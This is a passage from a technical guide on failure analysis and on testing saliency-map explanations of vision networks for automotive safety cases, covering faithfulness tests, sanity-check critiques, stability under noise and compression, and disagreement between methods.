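|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Head turned by more than 60 degrees, with light from above 45 degrees | A bag in a child seat |
| Functional insufficiency | Poor accuracy when the eyes are barely visible and in shadow | Poor generalisation to child seats that hold objects |
| Wrong output | Wrong gaze direction | Wrong seat class |
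| Effect on the system | No warning to a driver who is looking away | False alarm |

The second cluster may contain more images, since people often leave things in child seats, but Attaoui and colleagues regard its result as a false alarm rather than a hazard. Cluster size is therefore a poor measure of importance, which depends on the harm that could follow and on how often the condition occurs in use.

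A rule makes the second factor easier to estimate. If the rule's condition holds with probability $q$ and the network's accuracy under it is $a$, wrong outputs under that condition occur in a share $q(1-a)$ of all images. If $q=2\%$ and $a=34\%$, the lowest accuracy for the more realistic head-pose simulator, the share is 1.3%. $q$ has to be estimated from data on real driving. The simulator's accuracy figure may also be wrong for real driving, because SEDE draws settings at random from the permitted ranges and real conditions are not distributed that way.

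Engineers then choose a countermeasure. For the child seat, Attaoui and colleagues suggest training on more images of seats with objects in them and, if that fails, adding radar. For the gaze network, the developers could add the missing class for eyes that look straight ahead. Engineers can also exclude a condition from the operational design domain, but this would be impractical for something as common as a person turning their head. After retraining, they should test the triggering condition again, because overall accuracy can rise even if this cause of failure remains. They should also cluster the failures again, since the new network may have new weaknesses.

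### Why other causes may remain

Clustering can miss a cause of failure even when the test set contains failures with that cause. Attaoui and colleagues varied how often each known cause appeared and counted a cause as found if at least 90% of the images in some cluster had it. Their best method found every cause that accounted for more than 18% of the failure images but only 85% of the rarer ones. Other leading methods found between 34% and 82% of the rarer causes. Images with a rare cause tend to end up in other clusters, or the algorithm discards them as noise.

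A cause that never appears in the test set cannot form a cluster at all. Suppose that a condition occurs in one of every 10,000 images on the road and always makes the network fail. A test set of 5,000 independent images has a 61% chance of containing no example:

$$(1-0.0001)^{5000}\approx0.61$$

The chance of at least three examples, still very few for a cluster, is about 1.4%. At ten images per second, a vehicle would meet such an image about every 17 minutes on average.

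## How do you test whether an explanation is faithful to the network?

Comparing a heatmap with labelled boxes only makes sense if the heatmap reflects what the network computed. If it doesn't, engineers can waste weeks searching the training images for a cue that exists only in the explanation method. In *Interpretability techniques*, a guidance page from the University of York, Ward asks developers to evaluate whether explanations are "faithful to the system process". A safety case that uses heatmaps needs evidence that they are faithful, as well as evidence about the network itself.

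### Why a convincing heatmap is not enough

A program could find pedestrians and colour them red without reading anything from the perception network. Reviewers who expect heat on pedestrians would approve every map. They would still approve if the network relied on zebra crossings, or if someone had replaced all its weights with random numbers, so their approval would provide no information about the network.

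Some real methods come close to this. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Several heatmaps looked very similar to the edge detector's output.

A gradient heatmap can show the edges in an image even when the network has learned nothing. A network with a single random 3 by 3 filter suggests a possible reason. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding activations are above zero. In a uniform area such as the sky, this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern and the gradient both change, so the edge appears in the heatmap.

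Researchers test a heatmap's faithfulness indirectly. A direct test would compare the heatmap with what the network relied on, but as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew that would not need the heatmap. The indirect tests change the network, change the image, use images where the cause of the network's output is known, or measure where the heat falls.

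### Randomising weights and labels

A faithful heatmap should change if the network loses what it has learned. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then continued downwards until the whole network was random, which took 17 steps for the image classifier Inception v3. At each step, they recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original.

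One of their measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares a small patch $a$ of one map with the patch $b$ at the same position in the other:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{c_1+2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{c_1+\bar a^2+\bar b^2}\times\frac{c_2+2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{c_2+\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(b)}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the mean values of the patches, "var" is the variance of a patch, and "cov" is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1, so a high score after randomisation counts against the explanation method.

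In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Method | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation (plain gradients, but with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back) | Fail |
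| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed |

Integrated gradients got a mixed result. The signs of the values changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the test image remained visible because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. An engineer who looks only at the size of the values could mistake a map from a random network for a real explanation.

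Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. Its heatmaps changed visibly, and with shuffled labels they became more disconnected. But on Inception v3 its SSIM scores stayed high, close to those of the two methods that failed.

One reason may be Grad-CAM's formula. In the earlier example with a head and a bicycle wheel, the two feature maps are active in only two of the four cells. If an engineer randomises only the later layers, the weights $\alpha_k$ change but the activations don't. Weights of −0.3 and 0.8 would move the heat from the head to the wheel, but the other two cells would stay blank with any weights.

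### What the critics of randomisation found

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make this point more generally in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful heatmap must leave the grass blank both before and after randomising those weights. They randomised the upper layers of VGG-16 and found that LRP maps still highlighted a golf ball and left the grass around it blank.

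Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak activations, with every strong one at least ten times as large as any weak one. Binder and colleagues prove that there is at most about a 3% chance that the strong group's contribution is positive and the weak group's is at least as large.

In ResNets, skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones. The network still behaved much as before, so a faithful heatmap should not have changed much either.

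Binder and colleagues also found that random noise gets nearly the best possible result on the randomisation test, although it contains no information about the network. A map of random noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map, which brings the second factor of the SSIM formula close to zero. They conclude that the test can show whether a heatmap responds to randomisation at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

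The result of a randomisation test also depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks in which the two maps should differ, such as placing two photographs side by side and letting only one determine the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the test on ordinary images, passed it on this task. Its map for the trained network highlighted only the relevant photograph (an espresso), while its map for a random network covered both the espresso and the irrelevant photograph (a baboon). *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that some results also depend on how the weights are randomised.

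### Randomisation tests on object detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to three detectors. They used guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both to explain the class and the box coordinates. For 15 images, they judged the randomised heatmaps by six visual criteria, such as whether the heatmap still looked like the output of an edge detector. The maximum score is 7, and a higher score means the heatmaps responded better to randomisation.

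| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The smoothed versions got the same scores as the originals. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. That is only partly convincing. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so, as they note, guided backpropagation works much like plain gradients on it, and plain gradients had already passed on classifiers. Some of the difference between detectors may therefore come from the explanation method.

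The paper's verdict is also inconsistent. In the results section, every method passes because all the maps changed to some extent, but in the conclusion only EfficientDet-D0 passes. Developers can avoid this ambiguity by setting the pass criterion before they see the maps. The study did not include Grad-CAM, so it doesn't show how Grad-CAM would perform on these detectors.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

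Another family of tests keeps the network and changes the image. The tester deletes the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, runs the network, deletes the next ones, and so on. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall quickly. With $x^{(t)}$ as the image after $t$ of $n$ steps, the deletion score is the area under the curve, as a share of the original score:

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{n\,f(x)}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{f(x^{(t-1)})+f(x^{(t)})}{2}$$

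The pedestrian network with the saturated head has the score $\min(h,4)+l+c$, where the evidence is $h=6$ from the head, $l=2$ from the legs and $c=1$ from the zebra crossing. If the three regions are equally large, ranking them by their true contributions puts the head first, but Grad-CAM ranks it last because the score's gradient with respect to $h$ is zero.

| Regions deleted | Score in the order head, legs, crossing | Score in the order legs, crossing, head |
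|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The first order correctly scores better on the test. The full curve also shows when the decision changes, which the area alone does not. This network reports a pedestrian only at 5 points or more, so it misses the pedestrian after one deletion in the first order and after two in the second.

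For insertion, the tester starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. Here the two orders score 0.64 and 0.40. Each is 1 minus the corresponding deletion score, because the regions contribute independently. When regions reinforce or replace one another, different heatmaps can score better on deletion and on insertion.

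Deleting a region in the example only removes its evidence, but deleting one from a real image also leaves a grey or blurred hole that may be unlike anything the network saw in training. The score can then fall because the image is unusual, even if the deleted pixels were unimportant.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on such images reached 63.5%. The modified images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like them.

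### Retraining after deletion

ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and the test images, then trains a new network from scratch. If the new network's accuracy drops sharply, the deleted pixels contained information that it could not get from the remaining pixels. In the original study, testing one explanation method on one data set took 25 training runs, five at each removal level (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels).

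An artificial problem shows the error that retraining corrects. Only 4 of its 16 inputs contain information about the answer, and the worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless ones first. When the researchers deleted inputs in this order without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless inputs, or 75% of the total.

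On photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by each of three popular methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) hurt performance no more than removing random pixels. Two methods that combine the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better.

For a safety case, the main objection is that the retrained network is not the one in the vehicle. Suppose the original detector recognises pedestrians mostly by their heads, and the heatmaps correctly show this. After the tester deletes the heads, the new network can learn to use the legs. Its accuracy barely drops, so the correct heatmaps get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can have this effect, which is one reason they test several levels of deletion.

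ROAR also favours blurry heatmaps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show this with two ways of deleting pixels that ignore the network altogether. On photographs of birds, they removed either scattered pixels or one rectangle, both chosen at random:

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
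| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Removing a rectangle of pixels can hide the whole bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves enough neighbouring ones to reconstruct the picture. The rectangle therefore looks like a much better explanation, although neither choice of pixels explains anything.

They then blurred existing heatmaps. A blur filter sees only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network. If $Z$ stands for the network and the explanation method, $A$ for the heatmap, $\tilde A$ for the blurred version and $X$ for the image, a basic result of information theory guarantees that

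$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce distortions in the test. Across the unblurred methods, a simple measure of how blurry the maps were accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

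This casts doubt on Grad-CAM's good results, because its maps are coarse and pixels are therefore deleted in large blobs. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in two retraining experiments on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and the other in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). In the 2021 experiment, it slightly outperformed a newer method, but the lead disappeared when the researchers smoothed the newer method's maps. Song and colleagues got inconclusive results when they blurred Grad-CAM's maps, probably because these were already coarse. They recommend reporting blurriness next to every ROAR score.

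### Images with a known cause

Researchers can avoid both strange images and retraining after each deletion by building a data set whose parts they control. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They can remove any part cleanly by rendering the image again without it. The training set also contains birds with missing parts, so the test images resemble those used to train the network.

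For each image, they remove one part at a time and record how far the class score drops. They then compare the ranking of these drops with the ranking of the heat on each part:

$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$, which is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. Unrelated rankings therefore score about 0.5 on average. Take a bird with these values:

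| Part | Drop in score without it | Heat on the part |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 5 | 4 |
| Wings | 3 | 6 |
| Eyes | 2 | 2 |
| Feet | 1 | 1 |
| Tail | 0 | 3 |

The rank correlation is 0.6, so the image scores 0.8. The heatmap gets most of the order right, but it gives the tail more heat than the eyes even though the network doesn't use the tail.

Further checks include keeping only the highlighted parts to see whether the network's answer stays the same, deleting them to see whether it changes, and penalising heat on irrelevant parts or background objects. Another check is whether the heatmap changes correctly with the class. If a bird shares its beak and feet with one species and its wings and tail with another, the heatmaps for those two species should highlight different parts.

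Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. All were weak at ranking the parts, even when they found the right region. Grad-CAM seemed to work better on the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 than on a vision transformer. It also tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because its grid is coarse and the parts are small. The methods' order of performance changed between networks.

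The measured drops are a simplification, because removing one part at a time treats the parts as independent. If either the beak or the wings is enough to identify the species, removing only one changes little, so both seem unimportant. Hesse and colleagues also acknowledge that cartoon birds do not represent all the difficulties of real photographs.

Testers can also create a known cause by changing the network, as with the blinded version of VGG-16. That test needs no artificial images, but it detects only one kind of error.

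### Why the location of the heat is a weak test

Localisation scores compare the heatmap with a labelled object. They may measure whether the hottest point lies inside the object's bounding box, what share of the heat lies inside it, or how much the hot area overlaps with the object's outline. They often need no extra labelling, since many data sets already include boxes. But they depend on the network as well as the explanation.

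The table gives the share of heat on the pedestrian for two networks, one that relies entirely on the pedestrian and one that relies entirely on the zebra crossing.

| Source of the heatmap | Network that uses the pedestrian | Network that uses the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly faithful method | 100% | 0% |
| Program that colours pedestrians red | 100% | 100% |

The program scores at least as well as the faithful method on both networks. On the second network, it hides the weakness a safety engineer needs to find. A low score is equally ambiguous, because either the network or the explanation could be at fault.

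One improvement is to join photographs of different classes in a grid and ask for a heatmap of one class. If only one of four photographs contains evidence for "dog", a map that spreads its heat evenly puts at least three quarters of it in the wrong place. The grid makes a faithful map less likely to score badly because of the network's behavior. But Hesse and colleagues warn that a grid can be as unlike the network's training images, which were single photographs, as an image with holes.

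### How far the tests agree

Whether guided backpropagation appears faithful can depend on the test. It failed the original randomisation test and did no better than random pixels under ROAR. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the patches that each method scored highest in 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain and integrated gradients. Plain gradients had passed the randomisation test, so the randomisation and blurring tests ranked plain gradients and guided backpropagation in opposite orders.

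Recent results for Grad-CAM are just as inconsistent. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tests heatmaps after keeping only the pixels whose importance is provably stable under small changes to the image. With input-layer heatmaps on a ResNet-18, deleting Grad-CAM's top pixels reduced the network's confidence less than deleting those of any other method, while LRP and RISE caused the steepest drops. Grad-CAM's score in the grid test was also close to chance. But Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, and with heatmaps from the final layer, deletion changed the prediction after the first step for most methods. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did well on deletion there, although their localisation was near chance.

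*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 200 photographs of defective products to compare RISE with a method suited to each network, which is Grad-CAM for the first three networks in the table. Each cell gives the suited method's score first and RISE's second. Overlap measures how closely the hot area of the heatmap matches the outline of the defect.

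| Network | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.41 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.13 / 0.17 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.67 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.14 / 0.21 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.51 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.10 / 0.16 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.24 / 0.12 |

Deletion and overlap rank the two methods in opposite orders on all four networks. Deletion and insertion give the same ranking only on DenseNet121, where the methods' insertion scores differ by less than 0.01. A developer could therefore defend either method by reporting only one metric.

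The table also suggests why results do not transfer between networks. Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny are both transformers, but Swin-Tiny processes the image in progressively coarser grids, as a convolutional network does. On deletion, Grad-CAM beats RISE on Swin-Tiny, as it does on the two convolutional networks. The comparison uses one random seed and few images, so the small differences in insertion may not be meaningful.

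Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable because they measure different things. Overlap with a defect depends on what the network has learned, while insertion measures what is sufficient for the network's output and deletion measures what is necessary for it. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, a master's thesis by Sakowicz (2022), a modified version of RISE improved insertion and deletion scores throughout, but improved localisation only in settings with large masks.

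The evidence about Grad-CAM is more limited for object detectors. Its low hit rate on Cityscapes measures only localisation, but it also averages gradients, which is a separate reason to expect poor results in crowded scenes. Developers who want a gradient heatmap of a single box should therefore start with a method that keeps the positions of the gradients.

### What to run on a particular network

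Test results depend on the architecture, so a developer cannot cite a published result showing that Grad-CAM passed on Inception v3 as evidence about a pedestrian detector. The developer has to test the actual combination of network, layer, output and explanation method. The table lists a reasonable minimum set of tests.

| Test | What to record | What counts against the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights | Which layers are random, how the scores changed, and the similarity of the maps with their signs | The scores change greatly but the maps hardly do |
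| Deletion and insertion | Fill colour or blur, step size, full curves and results for control masks | A control mask does as well as the heatmap |
| Known cause | The planted cue and proof that the network uses it | Little heat on the cue, or equal heat in a network that ignores it |

The change in the scores matters because of Binder and colleagues' objection. If randomising a layer leaves the pedestrian score almost unchanged, a stable heatmap is no cause for concern.

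A deletion test needs at least two kinds of fill, such as blur and the average colour. If the heatmap outperforms the baseline with only one, the result may depend on how the network reacts to that fill. For a detector, the tester also has to track the original box, because the detector may move it or report another pedestrian after a deletion. The similarity formula from D-RISE is therefore a better measure than the highest pedestrian score in the image.

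The controls should include random pixels, an edge detector and a mask as blurry as the heatmap. For a detector, a plain rectangle inside the predicted box is a harder control, because it tests whether the heatmap adds anything to the box. If the heatmap beats the rectangle for 270 of 500 independently chosen pedestrians, its win rate is 54%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 58%, so it may be no better than the rectangle.

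Developers can test an explanation against a known cause by rendering the same pedestrian in a driving simulator with and without the zebra crossing, or with the legs hidden behind a car. The change in the detector's score shows how much each part mattered, and the heatmap should rank the parts in the same order. Developers can also train a copy of the network to rely on a planted cue and check whether the heatmap highlights it, but the copy has different weights, so passing this test is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful to the original network.

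Averages can also hide failures here. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the response to randomised labels varied between classes, so developers should report results separately for pedestrians, cyclists and other classes, and for near and distant objects. Grad-CAM is most likely to fail on a small pedestrian who fits inside one cell of the feature map, and an average over large, nearby pedestrians would not reveal that failure.

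## Are explanations stable, and do people read them correctly?

A heatmap that is faithful to the network can still be poor evidence if it is unstable or if people misread it. For example, if slight camera noise moves the highlighted region from a pedestrian to the kerb, an engineer who sees only one of the two heatmaps may draw the wrong conclusion.

### Measuring how far a heatmap moves

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in a heatmap $\Phi$ when the image $x$ changes by at most $r$:

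$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\rVert$$

Software cannot test every image $y$, so it tests a random sample. *DocXEval* (2026), for example, adds random noise between $-r$ and $r$, recomputes the explanation each time and keeps the largest change. Average sensitivity is the mean change instead. Suppose a heatmap with the values (2, 0, 0, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0, 0) for one noisy copy and (2, 0, 0, 1) for another. The changes are 1.41 and 1, so the estimated max-sensitivity is 1.41 and the average is about 1.21. The estimated max-sensitivity is a lower limit on the true value, because an untested copy might change the heatmap more.

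Stability counts in an explanation's favour only if the explanation also passes tests of faithfulness, because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, a method producing the same heatmap for every image has a perfect sensitivity score of zero.

### Same output, different heatmap

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered the brightness of each pixel by 8 steps. The network's labels stayed the same and its confidence hardly changed, but on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. This was true of plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP.

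The result is less serious than it sounds, because 1,000 pixels are only 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, and Ghorbani and colleagues note that random noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact. Deliberately chosen changes altered the heatmaps more, and in one picture of a truck they moved the heat to a cloud above it.

A test on vision transformers in *AtomEx* (2026) includes Grad-CAM, which that experiment did not. The table shows the overlap (intersection over union) between the highlighted region and the original one for images whose classification did not change. Each cell lists beagles first and school buses second.

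| Change to the image | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise (0.02) | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Stronger noise (0.05) | 0.48 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| 10% darker | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 10% brighter | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.87 |

An overlap of 0.48 means that two regions of equal size share about 65% of their area. Grad-CAM was stable under changes in brightness but not under noise. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, was the most stable of the three under noise. However, it does not use the class score and gives the same heatmap for "pedestrian" as for "cyclist", so its stability is little help in understanding how the network chose between them.

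Averages also hide large differences between images. *CAMEO* (2026) added imperceptible noise to 3,000 skin photographs and compared the Grad-CAM maps from before and after. Their mean structural similarity was 0.758, but for 24.8% of the images it was below 0.7, the developers' chosen limit for a stable explanation.

A more accurate network does not necessarily have more stable heatmaps. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) tested 90 versions of three networks, saved at different stages of training. As accuracy rose, Grad-CAM heatmaps for VGG16 and ResNet50 became much more sensitive to small input changes. The paper's abstract reports falling sensitivity for ResNet50, but its results section reports the opposite for Grad-CAM. Sensitivity was highest for VGG16 and lowest for ConvNeXt, a newer design.

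Grad-CAM's formula may explain part of the difference. In a network with the pooling step that CAM requires, the weights $w_k$ are fixed, so a heatmap can change only as much as the feature maps do:

$$|H_{ij}-H'_{ij}|\le\sum_k|w_k|\,\big|A^k_{ij}-A'^k_{ij}\big|$$

VGG16 has several non-linear layers after its last feature maps. A small change in the image can switch neurons in those layers on or off, which changes Grad-CAM's weights.

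### When is a changed heatmap a fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the fragility they found is in the network and does not show that the explanation methods are broken. A gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one image, even if a nearly identical image has a very different gradient.

Take a network whose score is the larger of two pieces of evidence, $y=\max(h,l)$, with $h$ for the head and $l$ for the legs. Let $l=3$ and let noise reduce $h$ from 3.01 to 2.99:

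| | Score | Gradient (head, legs) | SHAP credit (head, legs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.01 | (1, 0) | (1.510, 1.500) |
| After | 3.00 | (0, 1) | (1.495, 1.505) |

The gradient map moves entirely from the head to the legs, although the score falls by only 0.01. Both maps are correct, because the score responds to small changes only in the larger piece of evidence. But either map would mislead an engineer who wants to know how much each region contributed. The SHAP credits measure those contributions and barely change.

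So an unstable heatmap may mean that the method is unsuitable for the engineer's question, even if it works as designed. To find out, the engineer can cover the old and new hot regions in both images and measure how far the score drops. If the drops change with the heatmap, the network has started to rely on something else. If they stay the same, the heatmap exaggerates the change. For methods that use random masks, such as RISE, the engineer should first compute the heatmap twice for the same image, since any difference between the two is due to chance.

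Dombrowski and colleagues showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) that deliberate, barely visible changes to a photograph can make the heatmap for a dog, for instance, resemble the heatmap for a cat in another picture. This worked for six methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, while the classification stayed the same and the outputs changed by only about 0.001. They did not test Grad-CAM. Gipiškis found in *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation* (2025) that explanations of segmentation networks are vulnerable too.

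Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to curvature. Imagine all the images with the same score as points on a surface. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it turns sharply where the surface bends sharply. If $h(p)$ is the gradient at image $p$, rescaled to length 1, they prove that for a smoothed network

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

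where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature, $d$ the distance between the images along the surface and $C$ a constant that depends on the weights. The number $\beta$ controls how sharply the network's activation functions bend. A ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The smooth replacement with $\beta=1$ has a slope of 0.475 at −0.1 and 0.525 at 0.1, so a tiny change in the input can no longer switch a neuron's gradient on or off.

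Using this replacement only when computing the heatmap largely undid the manipulations in their tests and took a single forward and backward pass, but the heatmap then describes a slightly different network. Yeh and colleagues nevertheless found that moderate smoothing usually improved both faithfulness and stability. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* goes further by proving that its heatmaps are stable, but it does not prove that they are accurate.

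### From one video frame to the next

A vehicle's camera produces a sequence of images, so engineers can also check whether heatmaps change smoothly over time. Noh and Chan (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, did this for networks that outline a heart chamber in ultrasound videos. Their measures include the average correlation between consecutive Grad-CAM maps and the distance that the heat's centre of mass $\mathbf c_t$ moves:

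$$C=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{corr}(H_t,H_{t+1}),\qquad M=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\mathbf c_{t+1}-\mathbf c_t\rVert$$

Heatmaps from two intermediate layers had average correlations of 0.09 to 0.31, much lower than for a layer near the output. Noh and Chan could not tell whether the explanations were unstable or whether the network's features changed as it combined information from several frames.

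In driving, the scene moves between frames. Suppose a pedestrian walks from the first of four cells to the second, and the heatmap follows exactly, changing from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). The correlation between the two maps is −0.33, which looks like a serious instability. If the engineer first shifts the earlier map by the movement of the pedestrian's bounding box, the correlation is 1.

*Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) saves computing time by calculating a D-RISE map for the first frame, then moving and scaling it with the tracked object. On four driving data sets, the moved maps had average correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 with newly computed ones, so the highlighted regions mostly moved with the object.

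The agreement was weaker for the pixels that mattered most. A set of pixels sufficient for the detector to find the object was extracted from each map, and these sets overlapped by only 0.33 to 0.71. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because D-RISE uses random masks. The method also assumes a rigid object that doesn't rotate, which fits a car better than a pedestrian whose legs are moving.

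### After compression

Developers often compress a network so that it runs fast enough on a vehicle's computer. They may remove some of its connections (pruning), train a smaller network to imitate it (distillation) or store its weights with fewer digits (quantisation). The compressed network can give the same answers as the original for different reasons.

*Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared Grad-CAM maps before and after compression, using only images that the network being tested classified correctly. The hottest point lay inside the object for 80% of images with the original network, 75% after pruning and 67% after distillation. Penalising differences from the original heatmaps during training raised the figure for distillation to 79%. But the earlier experiments with clothing and shortcuts showed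 that a penalty on heatmaps can improve their appearance more than the network's behaviour, so developers would need to test the behaviour separately.

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, reduced the weights of five networks to 8 bits. They produced heatmaps before and after this compression using Grad-CAM and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of an image. The table gives the average correlation between the original heatmaps and those from the compressed networks.

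| Network | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Deletion and insertion scores changed little, so the new heatmaps were about as faithful to the compressed networks as the old ones were to the originals. This suggests that at least some of the change in the heatmaps came from changes in the networks. The study covers only two simple tasks, telling pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, so its figures may not apply to a pedestrian detector.

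Among images that only the original network classified correctly, the Grad-CAM maps had negative average correlations. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the compressed networks relied on different regions, but the correlations could also be negative because each heatmap explains the class that its own network chose. The two maps would then explain different classes, and in a two-class task evidence for one class tends to count against the other.

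Heatmaps of the original network are weak evidence about its compressed version, so a safety case should use heatmaps of the version that will run in the vehicle. If the vehicle's chip cannot compute gradients, engineers can compute the heatmaps on a simulated copy of that version, provided they show that its outputs match those of the chip.

### When methods disagree

Compressing EfficientNet-B0 changed its Grad-CAM explanations moderately but its LIME explanations almost completely. Researchers call such conflicts between methods the disagreement problem. LIME's random sampling is unlikely to be the whole cause, because its heatmaps for DenseNet161 hardly changed.

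Some disagreement between methods is legitimate because they can measure different things, as the gradient and SHAP do in the example with the head and legs. Engineers can avoid this kind of conflict by deciding which meaning of "decisive" they need before they choose a method.

Even methods that address the same question can differ in their baseline, layer or type of mask. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that no uniquely correct explanation exists, even for someone who knows everything about the algorithm. A company with an interest in the outcome can therefore, without falsifying anything, choose an explanation that an examiner has no basis to contest.

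### Altered networks and outside assessors

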